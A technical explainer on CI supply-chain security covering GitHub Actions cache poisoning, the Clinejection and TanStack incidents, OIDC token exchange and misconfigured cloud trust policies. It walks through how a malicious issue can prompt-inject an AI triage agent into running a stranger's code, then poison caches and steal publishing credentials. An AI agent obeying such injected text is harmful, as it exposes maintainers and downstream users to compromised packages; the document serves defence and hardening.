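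A job has this access even if its workflow never mentions caching. Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that code running in the job can choose any cache key. The permissions block does control one cache operation, deleting an entry through GitHub's API, which requires a job token with `actions: write`. But an attacker without that permission can fill the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the old entries. Khan says this became much easier in November 2025, when GitHub began deleting entries as soon as a repository exceeded its cache limit instead of once a day.

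Suppose the octo/widgets team has split its triage workflow in two, so the agent's job token can read the code but can't change anything. Before June 2026, an attack could still have reached the release job:

1. A stranger opens an issue that persuades the agent to run the stranger's program.
2. The program can't push code, but it can use the runtime token to crowd the team's saved dependencies out of the cache.
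3. It saves an altered copy of the dependencies under the key the release job will look for. The workflow file and the lock file are public, so the key is easy to predict.
4. The triage job ends. GitHub destroys the runner and the job's tokens expire, but the altered files stay in the cache.
5. A few days later, the team releases a new version. The release job restores the altered dependencies and runs them during the build, with access to the package registry and AWS.

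The source code never changes, so a maintainer who reviews every commit won't notice anything.

Researchers had demonstrated cache poisoning well before these attacks. Khan published work on it in 2024 and has also shown how to use it against Angular, Google's web framework. According to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*, bug-bounty reports in 2024 exposed the weakness at Angular, the web documentation project MDN and the blockchain project Hyperledger.

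### Clinejection

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude sorted new issues. Any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and the workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's instructions. Claude could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

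The maintainers had limited the job token so that it could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't push code, according to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident. Khan found only one stored secret directly exposed to the agent, the key for calling Claude.

Another workflow, which published a test version of Cline every night, held more valuable credentials. It had publishing tokens for npm (the main registry for JavaScript packages) and two extension marketplaces, and it restored its dependencies from the default branch's cache. Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but anyone who stole the nightly tokens could publish those releases without it. The marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, not to one extension, and on npm the test and production versions belonged to the same package.

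Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline. After he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong npm token. The npm management page the team checked showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The new version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the user's machine. The release was available for about eight hours, and Cline found no other changes except the version number. The Hacker News (2026) quoted Henrik Plate, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, who considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service.

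Accounts of Clinejection often run Khan's research and the real attack together, but the evidence for each is different:

| Stage | What Khan showed | What is known about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| An issue makes the agent run a stranger's code | It worked in every test on a copy of the repository | No public evidence of which issue, if any, the attacker used |
| A poisoned cache reaches the nightly release | He described this stage but didn't carry it out | Unusual failures in nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February suggest that somebody did |
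| The attacker steals publishing tokens | He described this stage but didn't carry it out | Somebody obtained a working npm token, but Cline hasn't shown how |
| The attacker publishes a release | He didn't attempt it | Cline confirmed the unauthorized npm release |

The failed nightly runs are the best evidence for cache poisoning, the middle step of the attack. Khan recognised an error that his own cache-poisoning tool can leave behind, and the npm workflow had failed in the same way. On 10 February, he received an anonymous email from somebody claiming to have working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, one of the two marketplaces. Rizwan describes the theft only as something an attacker "could" have done. The attacker probably got in through the triage agent, since its workflow was open to everybody, but neither account proves this.

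Cline has since removed caching from the workflows that hold publishing credentials. It also replaced its stored npm token with publishing through OIDC.

### TanStack

TanStack, a collection of libraries for building websites, was already publishing to npm through OIDC when an attacker reached its release workflow in May 2026. The attacker got in through a pull request from a fork. One of TanStack's workflows measured how each pull request would change the size of the code users download. It ran on `pull_request_target` and executed the contributor's code, which made it vulnerable to a pwn request.

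The security company Strobes reconstructed the timing. The attacker opened the pull request on 11 May at about 10:49 UTC, with a title suggesting an unfinished simplification. TanStack's ordinary `pull_request` workflow held the run for approval, which nobody gave, but the size-measuring workflow started automatically. At 11:29, its job saved a poisoned 1.1 GB copy of TanStack's dependencies to the default branch's cache. Two minutes later, the attacker changed the pull request so that it appeared to contain no edits.

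The poisoned files sat in the cache for nearly eight hours. When the release workflow restored them, the malicious code took an OIDC token from the runner's memory and exchanged it for permission to publish. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321*, the US government's record of the vulnerability, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, without modifying the release workflow. traeai's *Postmortem*, a copy of TanStack's report, confirms that the attacker stole no npm tokens.

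OIDC removes the need for a stored token like the one Cline lost, but it couldn't protect TanStack's release job, which was already running the attacker's code. The packages carried valid provenance, a signed record of the workflow that built them. The record was accurate because TanStack's real release workflow had built them from poisoned files.

Anyone who installed one of these versions risked having their cloud, GitHub and SSH credentials stolen. The malware also used stolen npm tokens to publish itself in other packages that its victims maintained. Carta (2026), in *TanStack Compromised*, counted more than 47 affected packages from TanStack, the automation company UiPath and others. trackr.live gives a later figure of over 170 for the whole wave of attacks, across npm and the Python registry PyPI. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the victims, though outside investigators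 found no sign that the attackers had altered the code the company delivers to users.

Outsiders noticed the TanStack releases within about 20 minutes, but nobody had noticed the cache entry all day. According to trackr.live, GitHub's audit log records when somebody deletes a cache entry through the API but not when a job saves one. The list of cache entries shows each one's branch, size and creation time, but not which job saved it. A poisoned entry on the default branch therefore looks much like a normal one. The run log may contain a line about the save, but a maintainer would have to know which run to check.

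### The June 2026 change

GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* announced that, as of 26 June 2026, a job gets a read-only cache token if it runs in the context of the default branch and was triggered by an event that a non-collaborator could cause. The job can still restore files from the default branch's cache but can't save any. If it tries, `actions/cache` logs a warning and the job continues.

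This blocks the cache write that the TanStack attacker made. It should also block the one in Clinejection. GitHub doesn't name the `issues` trigger in its announcement, but anyone can open an issue on a public repository and the resulting job runs on the default branch, so both conditions appear to apply. A misled triage agent can still run a stranger's code and expose the model provider's key.

The change leaves several other routes open:

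| Route | Status after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| A job started by `pull_request_target` or `issue_comment` saves to the default branch's cache | Closed on github.com |
| A `workflow_run` job that follows a fork's pull request does the same | Closed on github.com |
| A job started by `issues` does the same | Closed on github.com, if GitHub applies its stated rule |
| A job started by `push`, `schedule` or `workflow_dispatch` handles untrusted input and saves to the cache | Open |
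| An outsider's job writes to the cache on GitHub Enterprise Server | Unclear; depends on the version |
| A job passes malicious files to another job as an artifact | Open |
| An outsider's job reads the default branch's cache | Open |

Triggers that GitHub trusts are the biggest remaining problem for coding agents, because GitHub checks who can cause an event but not who wrote the material the job will read. Suppose the octo/widgets team runs its triage agent once a night instead of after every new issue. The agent still reads the same strangers' text, but the job now starts on `schedule`, so it can write to the default branch's cache again. The same happens if a maintainer starts the agent by hand with `workflow_dispatch`.

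The change is less certain to apply to GitHub Enterprise Server, which organizations run on their own machines. GitHub announced it for github.com and GitHub with Data Residency, which keeps customers' data in a particular region, but didn't mention Enterprise Server. The documentation for Enterprise Server 3.21 does describe the same read-only access. trackr.live advises administrators to test the version they use.

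The June change doesn't affect artifacts, so an outsider's job can still use them to pass malicious files to a job with more privileges. Artifacts are somewhat safer than caches because a job receives an artifact only if its workflow downloads one, whereas a cache search can return a file that another workflow planted.

Maintainers may eventually be able to set a job's cache access through `cache-mode`, a proposed setting (GitHub community discussion 194493). In July 2026, GitHub's developers added code to `actions/cache` that can skip caching according to this mode and warn when a job isn't allowed to read the cache. The June change never blocks reading, so by adding this warning the developers seem to be preparing for tighter limits. GitHub's later summary of its released security features doesn't include `cache-mode`, so the setting probably isn't ready for general use.

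### What else a read-only job can do

A permissions block limits only one credential, so a maintainer who sees `contents: read` can't assume the job is harmless. The job may also have stored secrets, and it can usually send data to any server on the internet. In a private repository, a misled agent could use its read permission to copy the source code and send it to an outsider. GitHub is previewing a network firewall for Actions, but it currently only records outgoing traffic. GitHub plans to add blocking later.

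Restricting the agent's tools would prevent much of this. Khan recommends giving a triage agent no shell or file-editing tools, only the means to read files and make the GitHub requests it needs. An agent that can't run programs has no obvious way to use the runtime token. An agent can label issues without a shell, but one that fixes bugs usually needs a shell to run the tests.

The release job needs its own protection, whatever the team does about the agent. trackr.live suggests different key prefixes for trusted and untrusted caches. That prevents accidental mixing, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who controls a job that can write to the default branch's cache, because the attacker can choose the trusted prefix. Cline and TanStack stopped restoring caches in their release workflows. If octo/widgets does the same, each release will take perhaps a minute or two longer because the job will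 have to download its dependencies again.

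## How a job exchanges its identity for cloud access

Even without a cache, the octo/widgets release job needs access to AWS and the package registry. It gets that access by exchanging OIDC tokens like the one the TanStack attacker took.

### The exchange, step by step

The team sets up AWS once, before any job runs. It registers GitHub as an identity provider and creates a role, a set of AWS permissions that a program can take on for a limited time. AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)* explains that a role has two policies. The trust policy determines who may use the role, and the permissions policy determines what they can do with it. For the demo site, the permissions policy might let a job upload files to one storage bucket and do nothing else.

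When the team tags a new version, the release job goes through these steps:

1. The workflow file declares `id-token: write` for the job.
2. GitHub gives the runner an address for requesting tokens and a bearer credential, a secret that works for whoever presents it. Both are in environment variables.
3. An action that logs in to AWS calls the address, presents the bearer credential and names an audience, the service that should receive the token.
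4. GitHub fills in the token from its own records of the job and signs it with a private key.
5. The action sends the token to AWS and names the role it wants. It needs no AWS credential to do this.
6. AWS checks the signature with GitHub's public key and confirms the issuer, audience and expiry time. It then compares the token's claims (its fields) with the role's trust policy.
7. If they match, AWS returns a temporary access key, made up of an ID, a secret and a session token. Later steps in the job can use it.

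The job chooses the token's audience, but GitHub fills in the claims that describe the job, so a program in the triage job can't request a token that describes the release job. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) points out that an attacker who knows every claim still can't forge a token, because only GitHub can sign it.

The audience prevents a service that receives a token from using it somewhere else. If the package registry receives a token intended for it and forwards that token to AWS, AWS should reject it. The audience doesn't restrict code inside the job because, according to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, any workflow with `id-token: write` can request a token for any audience.

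### What the token contains

Decoded, the main part of the release job's token might look like this (the real issuer value is a web address):

```json
{
  "iss": "GitHub's token service",
  "aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "sub": "repo:octo/widgets:environment:production",
  "repository": "octo/widgets",
  "repository_id": "456789",
  "workflow_ref": "octo/widgets/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/tags/v2.4.0",
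  "ref": "refs/tags/v2.4.0",
  "environment": "production",
  "event_name": "push",
  "actor": "maria",
  "runner_environment": "github-hosted",
  "run_id": "1001",
  "iat": 1791374400,
  "exp": 1791374700
}
```

GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* defines these claims and about twenty others:

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The service that issued the token |
| `aud` | The service that should receive it |
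| `sub` | The subject: the repository plus, for this job, its environment |
| `repository`, `repository_id` | The repository's name, and a number that survives a change of name |
| `workflow_ref` | The workflow file, and the branch or tag that holds this version of it |
| `ref` | The branch or tag that triggered the run |
| `environment` | The deployment environment that the job names |
| `event_name` | The trigger |
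| `actor` | The account that started the run |
| `runner_environment` | Whether the job uses GitHub's machine or a self-hosted one |
| `run_id` | The workflow run |
| `iat`, `exp` | The times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970 |

Trust policies usually check the subject claim, whose format depends on the job. If the job names an environment, the subject ends with the environment's name. Otherwise it ends with `pull_request` for a pull request event, or with the branch or tag for most other events. For repositories created after 15 July 2026, the subject also includes permanent ID numbers, so that nobody can gain access by reusing an abandoned name.

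By default, the subject doesn't include the workflow. Two workflows that run on the same branch without an environment get the same subject, even if one deploys the website and the other labels issues. To tell them apart, a service has to check another claim as well.

### How the three clouds check the token

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Entra (Microsoft's identity service, which controls access to its Azure cloud) all accept GitHub's tokens, but their rules differ:

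| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Entra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the method | Role assumption | Workload identity federation | Federated credentials |
| Where the team writes the rule | In the role's trust policy | In a condition on the identity provider, plus a grant of access to resources | In a federated credential on an application or managed identity |
| What the rule can test | Audience, subject and nine other GitHub claims | Any claim, through an expression | Normally an exact issuer, subject and audience |
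| How long access lasts | 1 hour by default, from 15 minutes to 12 hours | 5 minutes, or normally an hour through a service account | Usually a little over an hour |

AWS could check little beyond the audience and subject in GitHub's tokens until February, when AWS (2026) announced support for more claims. These include the repository, branch or tag, environment, actor and workflow name. GitHub's AWS guide still has a note that custom claims are unavailable in AWS, but AWS's documentation is the better authority.

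The octo/widgets team can now require both the `production` environment and a version tag. It still can't check `runner_environment` or `workflow_ref` directly. AWS can check the workflow's name, but this is weaker than checking its file path because two workflow files can share a name.

On Google Cloud, the team writes an expression that compares claims with expected values, and must also grant the resulting identity access to particular resources. *Examples for Authenticating to Google Cloud from GitHub Actions* shows the direct method, in which the grant goes to the pool of outside identities. Alternatively, the job can act as a service account, a Google identity meant for programs. The instructions for Google's login action, in a copy on Ecosyste.ms, warn that credentials derived from GitHub's token expire when that token does, after five minutes. This limit probably doesn't apply to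 an access token the job has already obtained for a service account.

Entra's rule is the simplest, and the team can't easily add a condition on details such as the type of runner. GitHub provides a workaround by letting administrators choose which claims make up the subject. For example, they can add the path of a reusable workflow (one that other workflows call), which the cloud then checks as part of the subject. The team should add the matching rule at the cloud provider before changing the subject format, since the new format takes effect with the next job and the old rule may reject it.

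### Access that outlives the job

The OIDC token in the example expires 300 seconds after GitHub issues it, but the AWS credential lasts much longer. Suppose GitHub issues the token at 12:00 and the job immediately exchanges it for an AWS credential. The job finishes at 12:04, GitHub destroys the runner, and the job token stops working. The OIDC token expires at 12:05. The AWS credential works until 13:00, because its lifetime doesn't depend on when the job ends. A thief who copied the credential could use it from another machine for 56 minutes after the job finished.

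An AWS token can therefore outlast the job, although GitHub describes the cloud token as valid for a single job. Requesting a shorter session helps, but the minimum for AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* is 15 minutes, which would still leave the thief 11 minutes in this example.

The program that makes the request also chooses how long the credentials last, up to a maximum set on the role. The team can't set that maximum below one hour. Even if the team's login step asks for 15 minutes, malicious code in the same job can make a second request for the full hour. If the team has raised the maximum to 12 hours for a slow deployment, the malicious code can request 12 hours.

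The login step can also attach a session policy, which restricts the credential to part of what the role allows. This is useful if one role serves several jobs. But code that can request its own token can leave the session policy out, so the role itself needs narrow permissions.

### Publishing packages with the same exchange

Package registries call this exchange trusted publishing. A maintainer tells the registry which workflow may publish a package. The release job then requests a second OIDC token, with the registry as its audience, and exchanges it for permission to publish. PyPI offered this by May 2023, and GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (July 2025) announced it for npm.

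PyPI compares the token with the configurations its projects trust. If one matches, PyPI returns a 15-minute API token for the project. This API token can also outlive a short job, but it can publish only to projects that trust the workflow.

For GitHub Actions, an npm maintainer registers the owner, repository and workflow filename, and optionally an environment. This rule is stricter than an AWS policy that checks only the default subject. If the octo/widgets team registers `release.yml`, a token from `triage.yml` won't match, even if both workflows run on the same branch. npm also rejects self-hosted runners for now.

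A package on npm can have up to ten of these configurations. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that a token needs to match only one. Adding a strict configuration therefore gives no protection if an old, loose one stays in place.

By default, npm configurations created since 3 September 2026 let a workflow stage a package but not release it. A maintainer has to approve the version with two-factor authentication, and the workflow can't use its OIDC token to do this. Maintainers can still allow direct publishing, and older configurations work as before. If TanStack had used staging only, the attacker could have uploaded the malicious versions but would have needed a maintainer's approval to release them. A hurried maintainer might have given it, since the versions came from the project's real release workflow.

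PyPI recommends a separate build job, so that the publishing job only fetches the finished files and uploads them. The project's dependencies and tests then never run in a job that can request a publishing token. npm's sample workflow instead gives `id-token: write` to one job that installs dependencies, builds the package, runs the tests and publishes. The sample turns caching off, which blocks the route the TanStack attacker used, but a malicious dependency from the registry could still request a token.

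Building and publishing in separate jobs protects the publishing credential, but it doesn't guarantee a safe package. Malicious code in the build job can still alter the files before the publishing job receives them. The publishing job will then upload the altered package with a valid token.

### What "keyless" means

Vendors and developers often call this arrangement "keyless". The name is accurate in that the octo/widgets repository stores no AWS key or registry token to steal or rotate. GitHub says removing long-lived credentials from CI is the most important thing maintainers can do to disrupt supply-chain attacks.

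The Cline and TanStack attacks show the difference between stored tokens and short-lived access. Cline's stored npm token still worked two weeks after someone may have stolen it. The TanStack attacker had no stored token to take and had to publish before the stolen access expired. That requires better preparation and leaves less time, but the attacker still managed to publish.

The job still handles several secrets while it runs, including the bearer credential for requesting OIDC tokens, the OIDC token and the credential it receives in exchange for it. Any code in the job can request a token, including the team's script, an outside action, a dependency's installer or a coding agent with a shell. GitHub's documentation shows that one ordinary shell command is enough.

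npm's documentation goes too far when it says that its short-lived tokens "cannot be extracted or reused", since the TanStack attacker did extract one. PyPI describes the risk more accurately, warning that an attacker who intercepts an OIDC token can use it to create API tokens until it expires. It advises maintainers to treat a trusted publisher like an API token, and not to let anyone start the workflow whom they wouldn't trust with the token itself.

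### Where `id-token: write` can lead

The `id-token: write` permission doesn't let a job write to its repository. What the job can do elsewhere depends on which services trust its identity. For example, a job with `contents: read` and `id-token: write` may be able to delete a production database even though it can't edit the repository's documentation. Anthropic's service can also exchange an OIDC token for a GitHub token, which may give the job write access to the repository.

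A reviewer can't determine the job's authority from the workflow file alone, because the trust policies are in AWS, at the registry and anywhere else the team has set up an exchange. If somebody later widens one of them, the job gains authority without any change to the repository.

Suppose the octo/widgets team starts deploying a preview of its site after every push to the main branch. It creates an AWS role whose trust policy accepts the subject `repo:octo/widgets:ref:refs/heads/main`, which identifies only the repository and the branch. The triage job has the same subject, because it starts on an issue event and so also runs on the main branch. It also has `id-token: write` so that it can reach the language model. A stranger who gets the agent to run a program could therefore obtain the preview role's access to AWS.

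PyPI says that workflows triggered by outsiders generally can't obtain OIDC tokens, except on `pull_request_target`. Workflows triggered by issue events should be another exception, since they run on the default branch with the permissions the workflow file declares.

The team can prevent this by putting the preview deployment in its own environment and requiring that environment in the AWS trust policy. The triage job doesn't name an environment, so its token won't match. AWS also recommends protection rules that limit which branches and tags can use an environment. Without them, someone with write access could add a workflow that names the environment and get a matching token.

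Connecting the triage agent to its model through OIDC is therefore safer than storing the model provider's API key only if the provider is the one service that accepts the triage job's identity. A misled agent could leak a stored key, and the team might face a large bill before somebody revokes the key. With OIDC there is no permanent key to leak, but the agent can request a token for any service.

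## Trust policies that admit the wrong repository

In the last example, the triage job could use the preview role because two workflows in one repository had the same subject. Looser trust policies also let in other repositories, including strangers' repositories. GitHub normally issues tokens for all its customers under the same issuer name, so a valid signature proves only that a token came from GitHub. AWS relies on the conditions in the trust policy to tell octo/widgets from every other repository.

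### Who gets in under each condition

Suppose the octo/widgets team is writing the trust policy for its release role. Every version of the policy requires the audience `sts.amazonaws.com`, and only the subject condition changes. A job also needs the `id-token: write` permission to assume the role.

| Condition on the subject | Who can use the release role |
|---|---|
| None, or `*` | Jobs in any repository on GitHub |
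| `repo:octo*` | Jobs in any repository whose owner's name begins with "octo" |
| `repo:octo/*` | Jobs in any repository that octo owns |
| `repo:octo/widgets:*` | Any job in octo/widgets, whatever its branch, tag or environment |
| `repo:octo/widgets:pull_request` | Jobs started by a pull request to octo/widgets, if they name no environment |
| `repo:octo/widgets:environment:production` | Jobs in octo/widgets that name the production environment |

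If a trust policy has no subject condition, the audience check gives no protection, because each job chooses its own audience. To assume the role, a stranger needs only its identifier, which consists of the AWS account number and the role's name. Many projects include this identifier in their public workflow files.

The condition `repo:octo*` matches any organization whose name starts with "octo", so an outsider could register octopus-tools and match it. Adding a slash, as in `repo:octo/*`, limits the match to octo's own repositories, but the role is still only as safe as the least protected of them. The security company BoostSecurity warns that any member who can write to one repository can run a workflow there and assume the role.

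GitHub's AWS guide includes the repository-wide form, `repo:octo/widgets:*`, as an example. At octo/widgets, this would let the triage job use the release role. It would also let anyone with write access use the role without a review, by pushing a branch containing a new workflow. Terrateam's *Hardening AWS OIDC* warns that a malicious pull request could add such a workflow. This is true of pull requests from the repository's own branches, but GitHub normally gives no OIDC token to pull requests from forks, so a stranger would first need to find a job open to a pwn request.

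A team might choose the pull-request subject to deploy a preview of each proposed change. This subject doesn't include the branch or the author, and GitHub takes the workflow file from the pull request. Someone who has stolen a team member's GitHub account could rewrite the workflow and use the role before anyone reviews the change. A role with this condition should therefore have access only to the preview site.

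For the release role, the team can require both the production environment and a version tag:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
    "sub": "repo:octo/widgets:environment:production"
  },
  "StringLike": {
    "ref": "refs/tags/v*"
  }
}
```

(In a real policy, the address of GitHub's token service comes before each claim name.) Someone with write access could still create a tag and a workflow that satisfy these conditions, so the team should also require a reviewer for the environment. Even then, a hijacked agent inside an approved job would get access, because the policy checks only where a job comes from.

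### Open roles in real accounts

In 2023, several groups of researchers looked for roles that any GitHub repository could use. Three of them collected role identifiers from public workflow files, then requested access with a token from their own repository. If the cloud provider returned credentials, the role was open.

For *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations*, Rijal, Nipper and Emek, who worked at Tinder, searched for open roles and expected to find one or two. Within a few hours they had found several affected organizations, though they didn't publish a total. One was AWS, where the open roles included one that published software images from its repository of code examples and an older one, labelled "admin", that the repository had used before. The researchers found a couple more at AWS, which fixed them all.

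For *From GitHub to Account Takeover*, the security company Rezonate tested about 1,500 AWS roles and Google Cloud service accounts and found dozens with no subject condition, which would be a few percent. It also looked for policies with a wildcard in the owner's name, but this was slower because the researchers had to register a matching GitHub organization for each target. They tried 20 organizations at random and got into one. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from well under 1% to about a quarter.

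Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023) covers more than 500 roles collected from over 275 AWS accounts, but reports only that "a number" were open. In *Abusing misconfigured OIDC authentication in cloud environments* (2024), a talk about Datadog's research, Tafani-Dereeper said "dozens" were. If he meant the same scan, at least one role in twenty was open. All these studies covered only roles whose identifiers somebody had published, so they can't show how common the mistake was in private repositories. They also probably tested many of the same roles.

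Datadog's best-known case was a role belonging to the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS). A workflow used it to copy the organization's GitHub repositories, including private ones, to AWS. The role could read and change every code repository in that AWS account. GDS fixed the policy within 26 hours of the report and found no sign in its logs that anyone had exploited it. GDS said the copies were only backups, so an attacker could have changed its websites only if staff had restored the altered code.

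The GDS team wrote its policy for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from text files, and put the subject and audience conditions in two blocks with the same name. Terraform kept the second block and silently dropped the first, which held the subject condition. The source code still looked correct, so a reviewer could easily miss the error.

Other teams probably copied the mistake. Wiz's *A security community success story of mitigating a misconfiguration* describes a popular tutorial with the same duplicate blocks, which its author corrected after Wiz got in touch. AWS's setup page also made the error easy to make. It had no field for a GitHub repository, so users had to finish the setup and then edit the policy by hand.

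### What AWS now refuses

AWS added the missing field, and on 18 August 2023 it emailed every customer who had an open role. On 6 September it began refusing new policies with no subject condition. A later note in Datadog's article dates this restriction to June 2025, but Tafani-Dereeper had shown AWS's error message in April 2024, so Wiz's September 2023 date is more likely to be right.

AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* explains that AWS checks a trust policy against the rule only when somebody creates or changes the policy. A role that was open in 2022 may therefore still be open if nobody has edited its trust policy since.

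AWS also catches only the worst errors. According to the message Tafani-Dereeper showed, a policy must check the subject and must not accept every value. The condition `repo:octo*` appears to satisfy that rule, although it lets in anyone who registers a name beginning with `octo`. He said in the talk that some faulty policies still got through.

A team can look for past misuse in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, which records the subject of each job that obtained credentials. If octo finds an entry for a repository it doesn't own, the role is almost certainly open. GitHub can give companies on its enterprise plan their own issuer name. If a role trusts only that issuer, AWS rejects tokens from outside the company even when the subject condition is missing.

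### Names that change hands

A policy that names the right repository can still let in the wrong people later. Suppose octo renames itself octolabs in 2025. The release job's tokens now have a new subject, so the team creates a new AWS role and forgets to delete the old one. After a waiting period, GitHub lets somebody else register the name octo. The new owner creates a repository called widgets with an environment called production, and jobs there receive tokens from GitHub with the subject that the old role trusts.

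Skverer (2026), in *Sub:jugation*, studied this problem using data from customers of his employer, Astrix Security. He listed the GitHub owners that the customers' AWS and Azure policies trusted, then checked whether each name still existed. Anyone could have registered 14% of the names in the AWS policies and 24% of those in the Azure policies. On average, more than 12 cloud identities trusted repositories under each deleted name.

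These percentages count names, so they don't show what share of roles was at risk. An attacker also has to find the identifier of a role that still exists. To see how often projects publish identifiers, Skverer searched public workflows over six months and found about 10,000 that used OIDC to reach one of the three large clouds:

| Cloud | Workflows found | Identifier visible in the file |
|---|---|---|
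| AWS | 3,710 | 814 (22%) |
| Google Cloud | 1,789 | 514 (29%) |
| Azure | 4,794 | 45 (1%) |

Azure had the most abandoned names but very few published identifiers, because most of its users keep those details in GitHub's settings. Skverer also counted about 60 deleted names a month among the owners he was tracking. He multiplied this by the 13% overall share of visible identifiers to estimate that eight cloud identities become available to attackers every month. The estimate assumes that each identity still exists after its owner has gone, which he doesn't appear to have tested. Another of his figures is clearly wrong, because 300 new workflows a day would make about 110,000 a year, not a million.

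Searching the logs for unfamiliar repositories can expose an ordinary open role, but it is much less useful here because the entry for the stranger's job contains the same subject as the old, legitimate entries.

### Permanent IDs in the subject

Skverer reported the problem to GitHub in February 2025. GitHub's solution was to put the permanent ID numbers of the owner and the repository into the subject. Deleting or renaming a repository doesn't free its number for anyone else. If octo has the number 123456 and widgets has 456789, the release job's subject changes like this:

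| Format | Subject |
|---|---|
| Names only | `repo:octo/widgets:environment:production` |
| First version with IDs, withdrawn | `repo:octo-123456/widgets-456789:environment:production` |
| Current version with IDs | `repo:octo@123456/widgets@456789:environment:production` |

GitHub announced the hyphenated version on 23 April 2026 and let existing repositories switch to it immediately. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* describes a flaw that one of the company's researchers noticed that evening. GitHub allows hyphens in names, so a stranger could register an organization called octo-123456 and create a repository called widgets-456789. If that repository kept the old format, its subject would be identical to the new one for octo's widgets repository. Once octo switched formats and updated its AWS policy, the policy would also admit the stranger's repository.

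The hyphen flaw could have affected any organization on GitHub, whereas the original problem affected only names that their owners had given up. ID numbers are public, and the real owner didn't have to give up the name for the attack to work. The researcher set up a test victim and a matching impostor, and the text that GitHub's settings page listed for the victim to trust was exactly what the impostor's tokens would contain. GitHub had already taken down the announcement, and it switched off the feature about an hour after receiving the report on 24 April. BoostSecurity knows of no actual attack, though another researcher spotted the flaw at about the same time and registered a name that imitated AWS.

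GitHub later brought the feature back with an @ sign, which can't appear in the names of owners or repositories. PyPI was never exposed to the hyphen flaw, because it checks the owner's ID number as a separate claim and ignores the combined text.

Sources disagree about when the new format became the default because GitHub changed the date. BoostSecurity quotes 18 June 2026 from the original announcement, but the corrected notice from GitHub (2026) and GitHub's current documentation both give 15 July. Repositories created, renamed or transferred after that date get the new format automatically. The change doesn't apply to GitHub Enterprise Server.

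The change also protects AWS policies that nobody has updated. If a stranger registers the abandoned name octo today and creates a repository called widgets, its token's subject will contain ID numbers and won't match a policy that expects names alone. The change doesn't help if the stranger took over the name and created the repository before the deadline, because that repository keeps the old format. Nor does it help if the policy has a loose condition such as `repo:octo*`, which matches both formats. GitHub doesn't say in its notice whether renaming an owner's account, as opposed to a repository, triggers the change. Deleting unused roles is still the safest course.

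### Moving existing repositories

Because octo/widgets is an older repository, it keeps the names-only subject unless an administrator opts in for the repository or the whole organization. Opting in or renaming changes the subject, and AWS will then reject the release job until the policy accepts the new one. The team can list both subjects in the AWS policy during the move so that deployments don't have to stop.

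Microsoft Entra normally compares the whole subject with one exact value, so its users need a second federated credential. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra*, a copy of Microsoft's announcement, gives this order:

1. Create a federated credential for the subject with ID numbers.
2. Keep the old credential for now.
3. Turn on the new format in GitHub.
4. Run the workflow and check that it can get an Entra token.
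5. Delete the old credential.

Microsoft says existing credentials will keep working for repositories whose name and subject format stay the same, so the summary above its text overstates the deadline in saying that organizations "must migrate" by late July 2026. The UK Ministry of Justice's *GitHub Actions OIDC Immutable Subject Claims* tells staff the same, but advises them to review their Azure deployments before switching many repositories at once.

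### Conditions on IDs, runners and repository labels

On AWS, the octo/widgets team can guard against recycled names without changing the subject format. It adds one line to the `StringEquals` part of its policy:

```json
"repository_id": "456789"
```

A stranger who takes over the name will have a different repository ID, so AWS will reject the token. The team should also keep the subject condition, since it limits access to the production environment. AWS recommends IDs over names in its list of supported claims, but the sample policy there omits the subject, which AWS's rule for new roles appears to forbid. The current wording of the rule allows a condition on either the subject or `job_workflow_ref`, the path of the file that defines the job, while the version AWS publishes for its European Sovereign Cloud mentions only the subject.

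`job_workflow_ref` is also useful as an extra condition. AWS can't check `workflow_ref`, but `job_workflow_ref` contains the same path for a job in an ordinary workflow. Terrateam recommends using it to admit only one workflow file from a repository. The octo/widgets policy can therefore require `release.yml` at a version tag, so a workflow added under another filename won't match even if it specifies the right environment. If the job calls a reusable workflow, `job_workflow_ref` contains that workflow's path instead.

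Some teams want to use the `runner_environment` claim to accept only jobs that ran on GitHub's own machines, because whoever controls a self-hosted runner can read the tokens its jobs request. Rezonate's researchers obtained a token for their tests this way. TrustFix says in *January 2026 AWS Condition Keys* that AWS can check this claim for GitHub, but AWS's own list includes it only for GitLab.com. An octo/widgets policy that relied on the claim would probably reject every job, because AWS would have no value to compare.

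Google Cloud can test the claim directly. On AWS or Entra, the team would have to include it in the subject. Entra also has a preview feature, flexible federated credentials, that can check the repository and owner IDs separately from the subject.

Large organizations may not want to list every repository in a policy. GitHub lets them attach custom properties, such as `team: payments`, to repositories and include chosen properties in OIDC tokens. This one appears as the claim `repo_property_team`. A cloud policy can accept every repository with that value, so a new payments repository gets access as soon as somebody sets the property. Anyone who can change the property can therefore also grant cloud access.

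Custom properties don't appear in AWS's list either, so an AWS user again has to put them in the subject. GitHub's example replaces the whole subject with one property and its value, which leaves out the owner. Another organization could probably produce an identical subject by defining the same property with the same value. An AWS policy that follows this example should therefore also require the organization's own `repository_owner_id`.

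## How CI logs hide secrets and when the masking fails

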